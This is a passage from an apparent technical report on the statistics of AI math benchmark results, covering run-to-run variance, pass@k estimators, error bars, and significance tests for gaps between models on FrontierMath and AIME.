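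For a fixed number of attempts, it is best to cover as many problems as possible, because adding a problem reduces both the variance from the choice of problems and the variance between runs, while adding a run reduces only the latter. Every run on Tier 4 already uses all the private problems, so the only way to add attempts is to run the model again.

### Repeated runs on 30-problem tests

Most of the evidence on how much scores vary from run to run comes from AIME, because running its 30 problems many times takes little compute. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine small open models with 20 seeds each on AIME 2024 and on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, an easier competition. They report standard deviations in scores of 5 to 15 percentage points across seeds.

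The upper figure is impossible if the attempts are independent. The standard deviation of a run's score is the square root of *V*_run/*n*, and *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) can't exceed 1/4. With 30 problems, that sets a maximum of:

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{30}}=9.1\ \text{percentage points}$$

The standard deviation of a model's score from run to run is at most 7.9 percentage points on 40 problems and 7.2 on Tier 4's original 48 (author's arithmetic). A model would reach this limit only if its solve rate were exactly 50% on every problem.

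The 15 points are probably the range between a model's best and worst runs, though Hochlehnert and colleagues describe it in a caption only as variation of up to 15% on AIME and 13% on AMC. With 20 runs, the range is typically 3.7 times the standard deviation, so a 15-point range implies a standard deviation of about 4 points. A standard deviation of 15 points would typically put the best and worst runs about 56 points apart (author's arithmetic).

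Their main results, from ten seeds per model, also fit this reading. The largest standard deviation on AIME 2024 is 8.9 points, for OpenR1, and most are between 3 and 7. The 8.9 figure is probably an overestimate, since ten runs are too few to measure a standard deviation well. The true value could be as low as 6 (author's arithmetic).

The limit depends on the attempts being independent. If a server fault spoiled a dozen attempts in one run and none in the next, the scores could vary by more than the limit.

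A standard deviation of 5 or 6 points is large enough to make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. The developers of OpenRS, a family of models trained further from a small DeepSeek model, reported gains of 10 to 15 points on tests including AIME. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the first OpenRS model and the original DeepSeek model with ten seeds each, and measured 28.9% for the OpenRS model and 28.7% for the original. They recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

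Abdin and colleagues did more runs on stronger models, testing Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models and several competitors 50 times each on AIME 2025. The table gives their averages and standard deviations. The last column, calculated for this report, is the run-to-run variance divided by the total variance, *p̄*(1 − *p̄*).

| Model | Average score | Standard deviation of one run | Run-to-run share of variance |
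|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 51.5% | 5.8 points | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 5.8 | 41% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 63.1% | 6.3 | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.4% | 4.3 | 27% |
| o1 | 71.4% | 5.7 | 48% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 78.0% | 4.6 | 37% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 82.5% | 4.9 | 50% |

Run-to-run variance accounts for between a quarter and half of the total variance. The report also gives score ranges of 30% to 70% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B and 70% to 100% for o3-mini. The DeepSeek range spans 40 points, but a standard deviation of 5.8 points would normally produce a range of about 26 points in 50 runs (author's arithmetic). The difference may arise because the report describes the distributions with smoothed curves, which extend past the most extreme runs. A range also grows with the number of runs, unlike a standard deviation, so ranges from experiments with different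 numbers of runs are hard to compare.

Averaging a few runs does not eliminate the variation. Abdin and colleagues report that two five-run averages for the same model can differ by 5 to 10 points. With a standard deviation of 5.8 points per run, 95% of such differences would be below about 7 points (this report's calculation), so the differences they report are at the high end of what chance would produce.

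Averaging over many runs removes most of the variation. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a small Nvidia reasoning model, gives the standard deviation of the model's average score on AIME 2024 as 1.8 points for 16 runs, 1.2 for 32 and 0.7 for 64. If the first figure is right, the square-root rule predicts 1.3 for 32 runs and 0.9 for 64 (this report's calculation). The reported 0.7 is a little low, perhaps because there were few averages of 64 runs to compare.

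Much uncertainty remains even after averaging over many runs. In the same report, the finished model averaged 72.6% on AIME 2024 and 64.8% on AIME 2025 over 64 runs. The 7.8-point gap is about eight times the standard error expected from run-to-run variation alone. But the two tests come from the same competition and have only 30 problems each. If 60% of the variance comes from the choice of problems, as in the middle of the table above, a gap of about 9 points between two such tests would be ordinary (author's arithmetic). Leaked problems may also explain part of the gap, since Liu and colleagues consider the 2025 problems less likely to have leaked into training data.

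### Two runs on Tier 4

For Tier 4, the best published evidence is Epoch AI's pair of GPT-5 Pro runs, which each solved six problems and disagreed on four.

Disagreements measure run-to-run variance directly. Two independent attempts at problem *i* disagree if one succeeds and the other fails, which happens with probability 2*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). The expected number of disagreements is therefore twice the sum of the *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), and that sum is the variance of the number of problems solved in one run. Four disagreements give an estimated variance of 2, or a standard deviation of 1.4 problems:

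$$\frac{\sqrt{4/2}}{48}=2.9\ \text{percentage points}$$

The usual standard error for a score of 12.5% is 4.8 points, so run-to-run variance would make up 38% of the total variance, similar to the AIME figures. But this estimate is based on only four disagreements, and the 95% interval for the run-to-run standard deviation is wide, from about 1.5 to 4.7 points (author's arithmetic).

The two runs also used different scaffolds, and GPT-5 Pro could search the web in only one of them. If the solve rate on a problem is *p* in one setting and *q* in the other, the probability of a disagreement is:

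$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)=p(1-p)+q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$$

The last term comes from the change of scaffold and is never negative. Some of the four disagreements may therefore be due to the new scaffold rather than chance, and 2.9 points is more likely too high than too low as an estimate for two identical runs.

Comparing only the two identical totals would have given a standard deviation of zero. Wang recommends estimating run-to-run variance from the results on each problem rather than from the totals. Wang tested both methods on simulated data with 100 questions and five runs, and the estimate from totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual problems. Publishing only the total for each run discards most of the information about consistency.

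For a claim about problems of this kind in general, the second run reduced the standard error only slightly, from 4.8 points to 4.3. An unlimited number of runs would reduce it to about 3.8 (author's arithmetic).

### Run-to-run variance from pass@2

The same information is available whenever someone publishes both pass@1 and pass@2. A model fails problem *i* twice with probability (1 − *pᵢ*)², so it solves the problem at least once in two attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)² = 2*pᵢ* − *pᵢ*². Subtracting pass@1 leaves:

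$$\text{pass@2}-\text{pass@1}=\frac1n\sum_i(2p_i-p_i^2)-\frac1n\sum_i p_i=\frac1n\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)=V_{\text{run}}$$

So the average gain per problem from a second attempt equals the average run-to-run variance per problem, whatever the distribution of solve rates. Problems that the model always or never solves add nothing to either the gain or the variance. For GPT-5 Pro, the gain is two problems in 48, or 0.042. This is the same estimate as before in another form.

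Run-to-run variance is better measured on the easier FrontierMath tiers, where Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on the 290 private problems. Pass@1 was 29% and pass@2 was 35%, a gain of 5.4 points before rounding. This gain equals the run-to-run variance, 0.054, which is 26% of the total variance of 0.293 × 0.707, or 0.207. A single run's score would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points. For ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system with web search, the gain was 6.9 points and the share about 35% (author's arithmetic).

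Wang offers a theoretical prediction to compare these with. It assumes that a model's solve rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters *p̄* and 1 − *p̄*, which puts most problems near 0% or near 100%. Averaging *u*(1 − *u*) over that distribution gives:

$$V_{\text{run}}=\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{2}$$

Half the variance then comes from differences between runs, whatever the score. That share is close to those for o1, o3-mini and Phi-4-reasoning on AIME, but twice GPT-5's share on FrontierMath.

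The most likely explanation is that FrontierMath contains many problems that GPT-5 had no chance of solving. For such cases, Wang suggests setting the solve rate to zero on questions that every model fails. If GPT-5's solve rate was zero on 54% of the problems, and its rates on the rest followed Wang's distribution with an average of 63%, that would reproduce both the 29% score and the 5.4-point gain. It would also leave about 56% of the problems unsolved after 32 runs (author's arithmetic), close to the actual figure of 54%.

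This is a fit to one model, but the reasoning should apply to other sets of very hard problems. If a model fails most of the problems in a set every time, its score will be fairly repeatable. That repeatability is of little use for predicting how the model would do on a different set.

### Which variance an error bar should include

Researchers disagree about whether an error bar should include both kinds of variance or only run-to-run variance. For GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4, the standard error is 4.8 points with both kinds included and 2.9 with run-to-run variance alone, and the gap grows with each additional run.

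On the fixed-set view, the benchmark's problems are a given, so the only uncertainty is how well the model does on them. Nobody drew the Tier 4 problems at random from a larger stock, so it can seem artificial to calculate how the score would vary if someone had. A standard deviation across runs makes no assumption about unseen problems, and anyone with access to the model and the benchmark can check it. Error bars of this kind are common. Wang points to Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, whose confidence intervals include only run-to-run variance.

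A Bayesian version gives each problem's solve rate its own Beta distribution and averages them. On hard problems it needs either many runs or a well-chosen prior. With a uniform prior and two attempts per problem, every problem that GPT-5 Pro failed twice would get an estimated solve rate of 25%. The model's estimated score would be 31%, two and a half times its actual score (author's arithmetic). The prior distorts this estimate far more than it distorts the intervals for a single overall score, because here it applies separately to all 48 problems.

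Miller and Wang take the population view, which treats the problems as a sample of similar ones. Wang gives the example of two models whose answers never change from run to run. On a test of 100 true-or-false questions, one gets 50 right and the other 52. A fixed-set error bar would have zero width, so the two-point lead would look certain. But each score could easily move by five points on another 100 questions, so the lead is not reliable evidence of greater ability.

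Wang accepts the fixed-set view when only the particular questions matter, as with a driving theory test whose questions are published or a list of important open problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a separate set of unsolved problems, is such a list, since solving one matters whether or not the model could solve others like it. But Tier 4's problem writers already knew the answers, and people care about a model's score because it suggests how the model would do on other mathematics.

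Epoch AI commissioned the problems rather than sampling them from Miller's infinite pool of questions or a list of research-level problems, neither of which exists. The calculation under the population view requires only that the existing problems be as varied as those Epoch AI would get by repeating the process, and that the model's result on one problem not predict its result on another. If several problems share an author or a technique, the error bar is too narrow.

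Commissioning a fixed number of problems from each field can also make the interval too wide. Suppose Epoch AI always ordered 24 problems from each of two fields, and a model solved 5% of the problems in one field and 20% in the other. The balance between the fields would be the same in every new set, so it could not add to the uncertainty. Allowing for this would reduce the standard error by only about 3% (author's arithmetic), far less than the difference between the two views.

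The fixed-set view avoids these assumptions, but its error bar doesn't cover problems outside the set. Tier 4's two batches came from the same organisation under the same rules, yet GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of one and 50% of the other. Averaging hundreds of runs on the second batch would have given a very narrow error bar around a score near 50%, without showing that the score on another batch could be much lower. The population error bar is therefore better for claims about research-level problems in general, even though its width is only approximate. The run-to-run error bar is right for narrower questions, such as whether a model's score on the same problems would hold up in another run.

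Neither error bar accounts for a change in how the problems are chosen. At the 2025 meeting, authors earned their reward only for problems that o4-mini could not solve, so the set partly reflects that model's weaknesses. If Epoch AI commissioned a new tier today and paid only for problems that GPT-6 Astra fails, Astra would initially score near zero on it, far outside any interval calculated from its 40 correct answers out of 41.

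## What pass@1 and pass@k each report

Anyone who runs a model several times on the same problems can publish its pass@1, its pass@k, or both, and the two can differ widely when k is large. A user who asks once can expect the success rate given by pass@1. Pass@k is useful to that user only if there is a way to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Estimating pass@k

Pass@k comes from tests of computer programming. In 2019 Kulal and colleagues had a model write k programs for each task, and they counted the task as solved if any of the k passed the tests. The result can vary a lot from one set of k programs to the next, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) generated more than k programs per task and calculated pass@k from all of them. Their paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced OpenAI's Codex model. They generated 200 programs for each of 164 problems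 and calculated pass@k for values of k up to 100.

Suppose a model makes *n* attempts at one problem and *c* of them are correct. (Here *n* counts attempts, whereas in earlier formulas it counted problems.) The estimate for that problem is:

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts, and the numerator is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. The fraction is the share of sets of k attempts that contain no right answer. If fewer than k attempts failed, every set contains a right answer and the estimate is 100%. The benchmark's pass@k is the average of the estimates over all the problems.

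This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true pass@k. Chen and colleagues prove this algebraically, but a shorter argument also works. Any k of the n attempts are k independent attempts, so the probability that they include a success is pass@k. The estimator is the fraction of all such sets that include a success, so its expected value is also pass@k.

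Putting the observed solve rate *c*/*n* into 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)ᵏ underestimates pass@k on average. For a problem with a solve rate of 50%, the true pass@2 is 75%. Two attempts produce no right answers a quarter of the time, one right answer half the time, and two a quarter of the time. The formula gives 0%, 75% and 100% for these outcomes, a weighted average of 62.5%. The estimator gives 0%, 100% and 100%, a weighted average of 75%. For GPT-5 Pro's two runs on Tier 4, the formula would give seven problems instead of the eight that the model solved (author's arithmetic).

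The shortcut's error shrinks as *n* grows, so a model can look better just because somebody ran it more often. The number of attempts varies in practice. *PythonSaga* (2024), a paper on a programming benchmark, reports that StarCoder's developers used 200 attempts per problem for open models and 20 for models they reached through an API. With many attempts the error is small. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints the unbiased formula, but the pass@10 it gives for a problem with 50 right answers in 200 attempts, about 94%, is the shortcut's result. The printed formula gives 95% (author's arithmetic).

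Applying the shortcut to a benchmark's overall score is a much worse mistake. GPT-5's pass@1 of 29% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath would imply a pass@2 of 50% and a pass@32 of almost 100% (author's arithmetic). The measured values were 35% and 46%. The calculation assumes that every problem has the same solve rate, but GPT-5 solved some problems reliably and others never. Two models with the same pass@1 can therefore have very different pass@k scores.

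### Two models that change places

In this invented example, two models make 16 attempts at each of five problems. Model A reliably solves three problems and almost never solves the other two. Model B solves each problem on some attempts but none of them reliably.

| Problem | A: correct of 16 | A: pass@8 | B: correct of 16 | B: pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 100% | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 16 | 100% | 6 | 99.7% |
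| 3 | 12 | 100% | 4 | 96.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 2 | 76.7% |
| 5 | 0 | 0% | 2 | 76.7% |
| **All five** | **pass@1: 56%** | **70%** | **pass@1: 30%** | **90%** |

On problem 4, for example, Model B was correct in 2 of 16 attempts. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight of the 16 attempts, and 3,003 ways to choose eight of the 14 failures. So 23.3% of the possible sets contain no correct answer, and pass@8 is 76.7%.

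Model A leads Model B by 26 percentage points with one attempt but trails by 20 with eight. A still leads 64% to 61% with three attempts, but B leads 70% to 65% with four. Both rankings are correct. A is the better choice for someone who will ask once and use the answer, while B is better for someone who can ask eight times and check the answers.

Developers can also choose settings that favour one measure over the other. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps pass@100 because only one of them has to be right.

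### Other ways to use several attempts

Several other measures use k attempts per problem and are easy to confuse with pass@k. One is the average score over k runs, sometimes written avg@k, which estimates pass@1, so its expected value does not increase with more runs.

A stricter measure, pass^k, requires all k attempts to be correct, which suits an agent that must do the same job every day without failing. By the same counting argument, its estimator is the number of ways to choose k correct attempts divided by the number of ways to choose any k attempts. G-Pass@k lies between pass@k and pass^k and requires a stated share of the k attempts to be correct. The table applies these measures to the two invented models.

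| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight runs (estimates pass@1) | 56% | 30% |
| At least one of eight correct (pass@8) | 70% | 90% |
| At least four of eight correct (G-Pass@8 with a share of one half) | 60% | 26% |
| All eight correct (pass^8) | 41% | 0.1% |

Majority vote takes the most common of the k answers as the model's final answer. It needs no answer key, so users could apply it themselves. Its score can't be calculated from the counts above because it also depends on which wrong answers the model gives. Model B is right on problem 3 in a quarter of its attempts. If its wrong answers are all different, the right one will probably win the vote, but if it makes the same mistake half the time, the mistake will win. In the second case, more attempts don't improve the majority-vote result, although pass@k would still approach 100%.

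In best-of-k, a selector picks one of the k attempts without seeing the stored answer. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the special case in which the selector is an oracle that knows which attempts pass. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training, solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% when the oracle chose from 100. When they instead chose the program to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, the score was 44.5%. This gain over one attempt was about a sixth of the oracle's (author's arithmetic).

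### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5

In October 2025 Epoch AI used repeated runs to estimate how much of FrontierMath the models of the time could solve. Some evidence from elsewhere suggested that pass@k rises in proportion to the logarithm of k, so each doubling of attempts adds the same number of points. If each doubling had added the 5.4 points that GPT-5 gained from its second attempt, GPT-5 would have reached 100% after about 13 doublings, or roughly 9,000 attempts (author's arithmetic).

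The GPT-5 data were the 32 runs on Tiers 1 to 3 from the previous section, each with ten times Epoch AI's usual token budget. Epoch AI also graded 16 ChatGPT Agent runs that OpenAI had carried out.

| Attempts per problem | GPT-5: pass@k | Gain from doubling | ChatGPT Agent: pass@k | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | | 27% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points | 34% | 6.9 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 40% | 5.9 |
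| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 45% | 4.8 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 49% | 4.0 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | | |

Each doubling added about one point less than the one before. Extending that pattern, Epoch AI expected GPT-5 to gain another half a point from 64 attempts and then stop, with a ceiling below 50%. Using the same method, it estimated that ChatGPT Agent could gain about six more points. Epoch AI acknowledged that a curve that grows very slowly but never stops would also fit the data. A bug had also made GPT-5 run at medium reasoning instead of high, and Epoch AI thought the ceiling might be a few points higher at high.

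To check the extrapolation, Epoch AI drew ten problems at random from the 125 that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. It solved none of them, and Epoch AI concluded that there was no "gold mine" of problems that 100 more attempts would solve. But the sample was small. Even if GPT-5 could have solved 31 of the 125 with 100 more attempts, a random ten would have missed all 31 about 5% of the time (author's arithmetic). So the check alone doesn't rule out a gain of more than ten points for GPT-5. The shrinking gains are better evidence for a low ceiling.

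Epoch AI then pooled all 127 of its runs, including 52 from its regular benchmark tests and 20 of o4-mini. Across these runs, 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%, had been solved at least once. The models mostly solved the same problems. Epoch AI sorted the runs into six groups, and 140 of the 165 problems had been solved in at least two of them. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other run had solved. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, probably because only it had web search and some problems depend on obscure published results.

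The 70% upper limit behind the article's title is a much rougher estimate than the 57%. Epoch AI added seven points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and about six more for all the other models, assuming they had as much left to gain as ChatGPT Agent. It also allowed for up to 10% of the problems being faulty. More attempts won't help if the stored answer is wrong, so faulty problems may account for some of the remaining gap.

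### Lucky guesses and long losing streaks

Counting a problem as within reach after a single success makes sense only if the model is very unlikely to succeed by guessing. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 32 blind guesses would include the right answer 99.99% of the time. Even the original FrontierMath standard, a less than 1% chance of guessing correctly, would not be strict enough by itself. At exactly 1% per attempt, blind guessing would solve 28% of the problems within 32 attempts and 63% within 100 (author's arithmetic).

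Most FrontierMath answers are much harder to guess than that, and GPT-5's 1,320 failed attempts at the ten test problems also suggest that blind guessing rarely works. Informed guesses, like those behind the first three Tier 4 solutions, are a bigger concern because each extra attempt is another chance for one to succeed.

The opposite error is to treat a problem as impossible because every attempt failed. By the rule of three, 132 failures in a row are compatible with a solve rate of up to about 2%. Chen and colleagues show a programming problem that Codex solved in 0.5% of attempts. At that rate, 100 attempts would all fail 61% of the time (author's arithmetic).

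In Epoch AI's crude step-by-step model, a problem with ten steps and a 50% chance of success at each has a solve rate of 1 in 1,024, so it takes 709 attempts to have a 50% chance of solving it. Epoch AI would still call that problem within reach, yet 132 attempts would all fail 88% of the time (author's arithmetic). A claim that a problem is "within reach" therefore needs to state the number of attempts.

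### How much pass@k varies

In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) made 128 attempts at every AIME 2024 problem with a small reasoning model and divided them into 16 sets of eight. Pass@1 was 27.7% with a standard deviation of 2.0 points across the sets, and pass@8 was 56.5% with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. On the 83 problems of their AMC test, the standard deviations were 0.9 points for pass@1 and 1.8 for pass@8. On both tests, pass@8 varied at least twice as much as pass@1, although both were computed from the same attempts.

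Pass@8 varies more than the average of eight attempts on problems that the model rarely solves, which hard benchmarks are more likely to contain. If the solve rate is 8%, eight attempts are about equally likely to include a success or not, so the measured pass@8 for that problem is either 0% or 100% with about equal probability. The average varies only a fifth as much. If the solve rate is 50%, pass@8 is almost always 100% and varies less than the average does (author's arithmetic).

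The variance can be read off the pass@k curve itself. Write *qᵢ* for the probability of solving problem *i* at least once in k attempts. Since 2k attempts are just two sets of k, the pass@2 identity from the previous section applies to whole sets as well:

$$\text{pass@}2k-\text{pass@}k=\frac1m\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)$$

The right-hand side is the run-to-run variance per problem of a pass@k score based on k attempts. Dividing it by *m*, the number of problems, gives the variance of the score. So pass@k is noisy where the curve is still steep. The 5.5-point standard deviation on AIME implies that doubling the attempts to 16 would add about nine points. On FrontierMath, GPT-5's curve was nearly flat by then, and its pass@8 would have a standard deviation of 0.9 points (author's arithmetic).

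When two models change places between pass@1 and pass@k, the reversal may be real or due to chance. In Epoch AI's experiment, GPT-5 led ChatGPT Agent by about five problems at one attempt and trailed by 12 at 16 attempts. Both gaps are more than three times the standard error from run-to-run variation, so the reversal is probably real for these 290 problems (author's arithmetic). Xu and colleagues report a reversal that could easily be chance. A variant of their model scored higher on AIME pass@1, 30.4% against 27.9%, but lower on pass@8, 53.3% against 56.7%, a gap of one problem.

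The standard deviations that Xu and colleagues report leave out variance from the choice of problems. For a claim about AIME-like problems in general, the standard error would be about 6 points for pass@1 and 9 for pass@8 (author's arithmetic). Making more than k attempts and using the unbiased estimator reduces only the run-to-run variance.

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, measured how many runs it takes for a ranking of models to stop changing. They ran 11 models up to 80 times on four competition sets: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 (Harvard and MIT) and BrUMO 2025 (Brown University). They then resampled the runs many times and recorded how many it took for each ranking to match the 80-run ranking and stay the same. The table gives the averages.

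| Competition | Ranking by average score | Ranking by best pass@k version |
|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025 | 44.2 runs | 69.5 runs |
| BrUMO 2025 | 27.1 | 48.5 |

On the two AIME sets, the pass@k rankings often failed to settle within 80 runs. Even the ranking by average score did not reliably settle on AIME 2025, and in the worst cases with 20 models, it did not settle on any of the four sets. Hariri and colleagues recommend replacing pass@k with a Bayesian score, but with a uniform prior that score ranks models exactly as the plain average does, so its faster convergence comes from averaging.

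The comparison is somewhat biased against pass@k, because the final ranking used as the reference was based on average score. In the five-problem example, a perfectly measured pass@8 would always put Model B first, which would count as a failure to converge under this test. Real models can differ in the same way, as GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent did.

A simulation in the same paper avoids much of this problem. Hariri and colleagues gave 11 imaginary models known solve rates on 30 questions, and all the measures eventually produced the same ranking, though pass@k took longer. The result supports ranking models by average score to find out which has the higher pass@1. It doesn't show that pass@k is a bad way to find out which problems a model can solve at all.

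### The case for pass@k

Epoch AI's main argument for pass@k is that if a model finds the right idea for a problem even once in 32 attempts, a later model is more likely to find it reliably. The list of solved problems also helps to interpret later scores, because pass@1 doesn't show which problems a model solved. Suppose a new model scores 57% in a single run. If it solved the same 165 problems that earlier models had solved between them, it is more reliable than they were. If it solved many problems that no earlier model had, it can do something new.

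However, the any-model count is a poor guide to where progress will stop. After the GPT-5 Pro runs, nine of the 48 Tier 4 problems had been solved by at least one model. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 in one run, including at least six that no model had solved by the earlier count (author's arithmetic). Epoch AI's ceiling estimates applied only to the models it had at the time of that earlier count.

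A mathematician with a new question has no stored answer to check attempts against, so a pass@32 success with 31 wrong answers and one right one may be of little practical use. This is much less of a problem when a computer can check each attempt. A program that verifies proofs can act as the selector in best-of-k, and pass@k then measures what someone could obtain by paying for k attempts.

### Unequal numbers of attempts

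Pass@k scores are comparable only when k is the same. In Epoch AI's pool of runs, GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems across 32 runs, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 29% in one run. GPT-5's pass@1 was also 29%. Deep Think's run solved two problems that no other group of runs solved, while GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one such problem.

The Erdős problems show how the same data can produce several scores. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (1 September 2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom selected the 68 open problems for their importance and difficulty. Models submit proofs or disproofs in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. In the benchmark run, five models each had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

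Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra alone, using larger budgets and modified agent setups. Across all attempts, including the benchmark run, Astra solved five problems.

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Adamczewski and Bloom also report in *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper on the benchmark, that 56 of the other 63 problems had two to five completed attempts each, and that all 172 of these attempts failed.

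Five of 68 problems is 7.4%, two and a half times the benchmark score. This is not pass@k for any k, because the number of attempts varied from problem to problem. Averaging the success rate on each problem gives 4.7% (author's arithmetic), which is closer to pass@1 but mixes runs with different budgets. Comparing Astra's five with Claude Fable 5.1's zero would be even worse, since Fable had one attempt at each problem and a smaller budget. Epoch AI says repeatedly that the five are not a benchmark score.

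The costs also suggest that repetition was not the main reason for the increase from two solved problems to five. All ten solutions that cost $300 or less were for problems 74 and 126, which Astra solved every time, so every solution to the other three cost more. There is no sign in these attempts that trying again at the benchmark's budget would have added a problem, but spending more per attempt did add problems. This is only suggestive, because Astra may have used its budget differently when the budget was larger.

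The budget limit affected the benchmark score. Astra disproved Problem 1 during the benchmark run, when OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices. Epoch AI's software therefore calculated Astra's costs at the rates of the cheaper GPT-5.6 Sol, which allowed each attempt almost twice the intended budget. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs, found that this solution had cost $405, and excluded it. With a $500 limit, the score would have been at least three of 68.

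Reaching the five solutions cost more than $220,000 in computing, or about $44,000 per problem solved (author's arithmetic). Adamczewski and Bloom estimate about $10,000 per solution from the benchmark run. Someone who saw only the five proofs and their individual costs, all but one under $700, would think solutions were much cheaper. Adamczewski and Bloom similarly criticize announcements of AI solving open problems as "a numerator without a denominator", because companies rarely disclose how many problems and attempts failed.

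By 29 October, the number of problems solved by people and AI systems had risen to 17 of 68, according to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were in OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch AI separately lists solutions from the benchmark run, its own other attempts and outside sources, and counts only those from the benchmark run towards a model's score. The page doesn't give the number of attempts for the outside solutions, so no model's success rate can be calculated from the total of 17.

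## When a gap between two models is real

GPT-5 Pro once held the Tier 4 record with six of the 48 problems solved, one more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Epoch AI reported that the lead was not statistically significant. Checking such a finding requires working out how large a lead could arise by chance between two equally good models. The answer depends on whether one knows only the two totals or also which problems each model solved.

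### Two totals and nothing else

When two scores are independent, their variances add, so the standard error of the gap is:

$$SE_{A-B}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2}$$

Miller calls this the unpaired analysis. If the two models' standard errors are equal, the standard error of the gap is √2, or about 1.4, times as large as either. Two models that each solve about half of 48 problems each have a standard error of 7.2 points, and the gap between them has a standard error of 10.2 points. The gap's 95% interval excludes zero only if the gap exceeds 20 points, which means one model must solve at least ten more problems than the other (author's arithmetic).

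In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro set a new record on Tier 4 by solving 15 problems, compared with nine for Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI called the new score a substantial jump, and few Tier 4 records have come with such a wide margin. The gap is 12.5 percentage points, with an unpaired 95% interval from −4.6 to 29.6 (author's arithmetic). Because the interval includes zero, the totals alone don't rule out that Gemini 3 Pro is the better model.

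The unpaired test applies when the two scores come from different problems, as with GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on the two batches of Tier 4. The model solved 7 of the 28 problems that OpenAI could see and 11 of the 20 that Epoch AI held back. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference, and a gap is conventionally called significant when p is below 0.05. The formula above gives a p of 0.03 for the two batches. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes instead of relying on a bell curve, gives 0.07 (author's arithmetic). Epoch AI called the gap "not significant", which agrees with the exact test but not with the usual formula.

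Fisher's exact test is more reliable here. Bowyer and colleagues simulated two independently tested models and found that, with few questions, the formula's intervals contained the true gap far too rarely. Fisher's test has at least its stated coverage at any sample size, though it tends to be too conservative.

### Which problems each model solved

If both models attempt the same problems, the unpaired test overstates the role of luck. An unusually easy set of problems would raise both scores, and the gap between them might hardly change. Miller's paired variance subtracts this shared part:

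$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

The covariance is positive when the same problems tend to be hard for both models. In Miller's example, two equally variable models have scores with a correlation of 0.5, and he says that pairing reduces the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. His formula gives a reduction of half, to 1/12 (author's arithmetic), so pairing helps more than his example suggests.

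When answers are scored right or wrong, each problem falls into one of four groups: both models solved it, neither did, only model A did, or only model B did. Problems in the first two groups add the same amount to both scores, so they don't affect the gap. Only the discordant problems, which one model solved and the other did not, provide evidence about which model is better.

There can be very few discordant problems: GPT-5 Pro's two runs disagreed on only four of the 48. Because the same model produced both runs, these disagreements also show that discordant problems can occur without any difference in ability.

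### The exact test and the six-problem threshold

Suppose two models, A and B, would solve the same share of all problems of this kind. Subtracting the share that both solve from each model's total leaves the share that only that model solves, so these remaining shares are also equal. Each discordant problem, meaning one that only one model solves, is then as likely to favour A as B.

Let *b* be the number of problems that only the leading model solved, *c* the number that only the trailing model solved, and *m* their sum. The p-value is the probability that *m* coin tosses split at least this unevenly:

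$$p=2\sum_{i=b}^{m}\binom{m}{i}\frac{1}{2^{m}}$$

The factor of two allows for either model to be the one ahead. This is the sign test, also known as McNemar's exact test.

If five discordant problems all favour the same model, p is 2/32, or 0.0625. If six do, p is 2/64, or 0.031. On single runs, a lead of fewer than six problems therefore can't reach the 5% level, no matter how much the two models' results overlap. A six-problem lead is 12.5 percentage points on the original 48 problems and 14.6 on the current 41.

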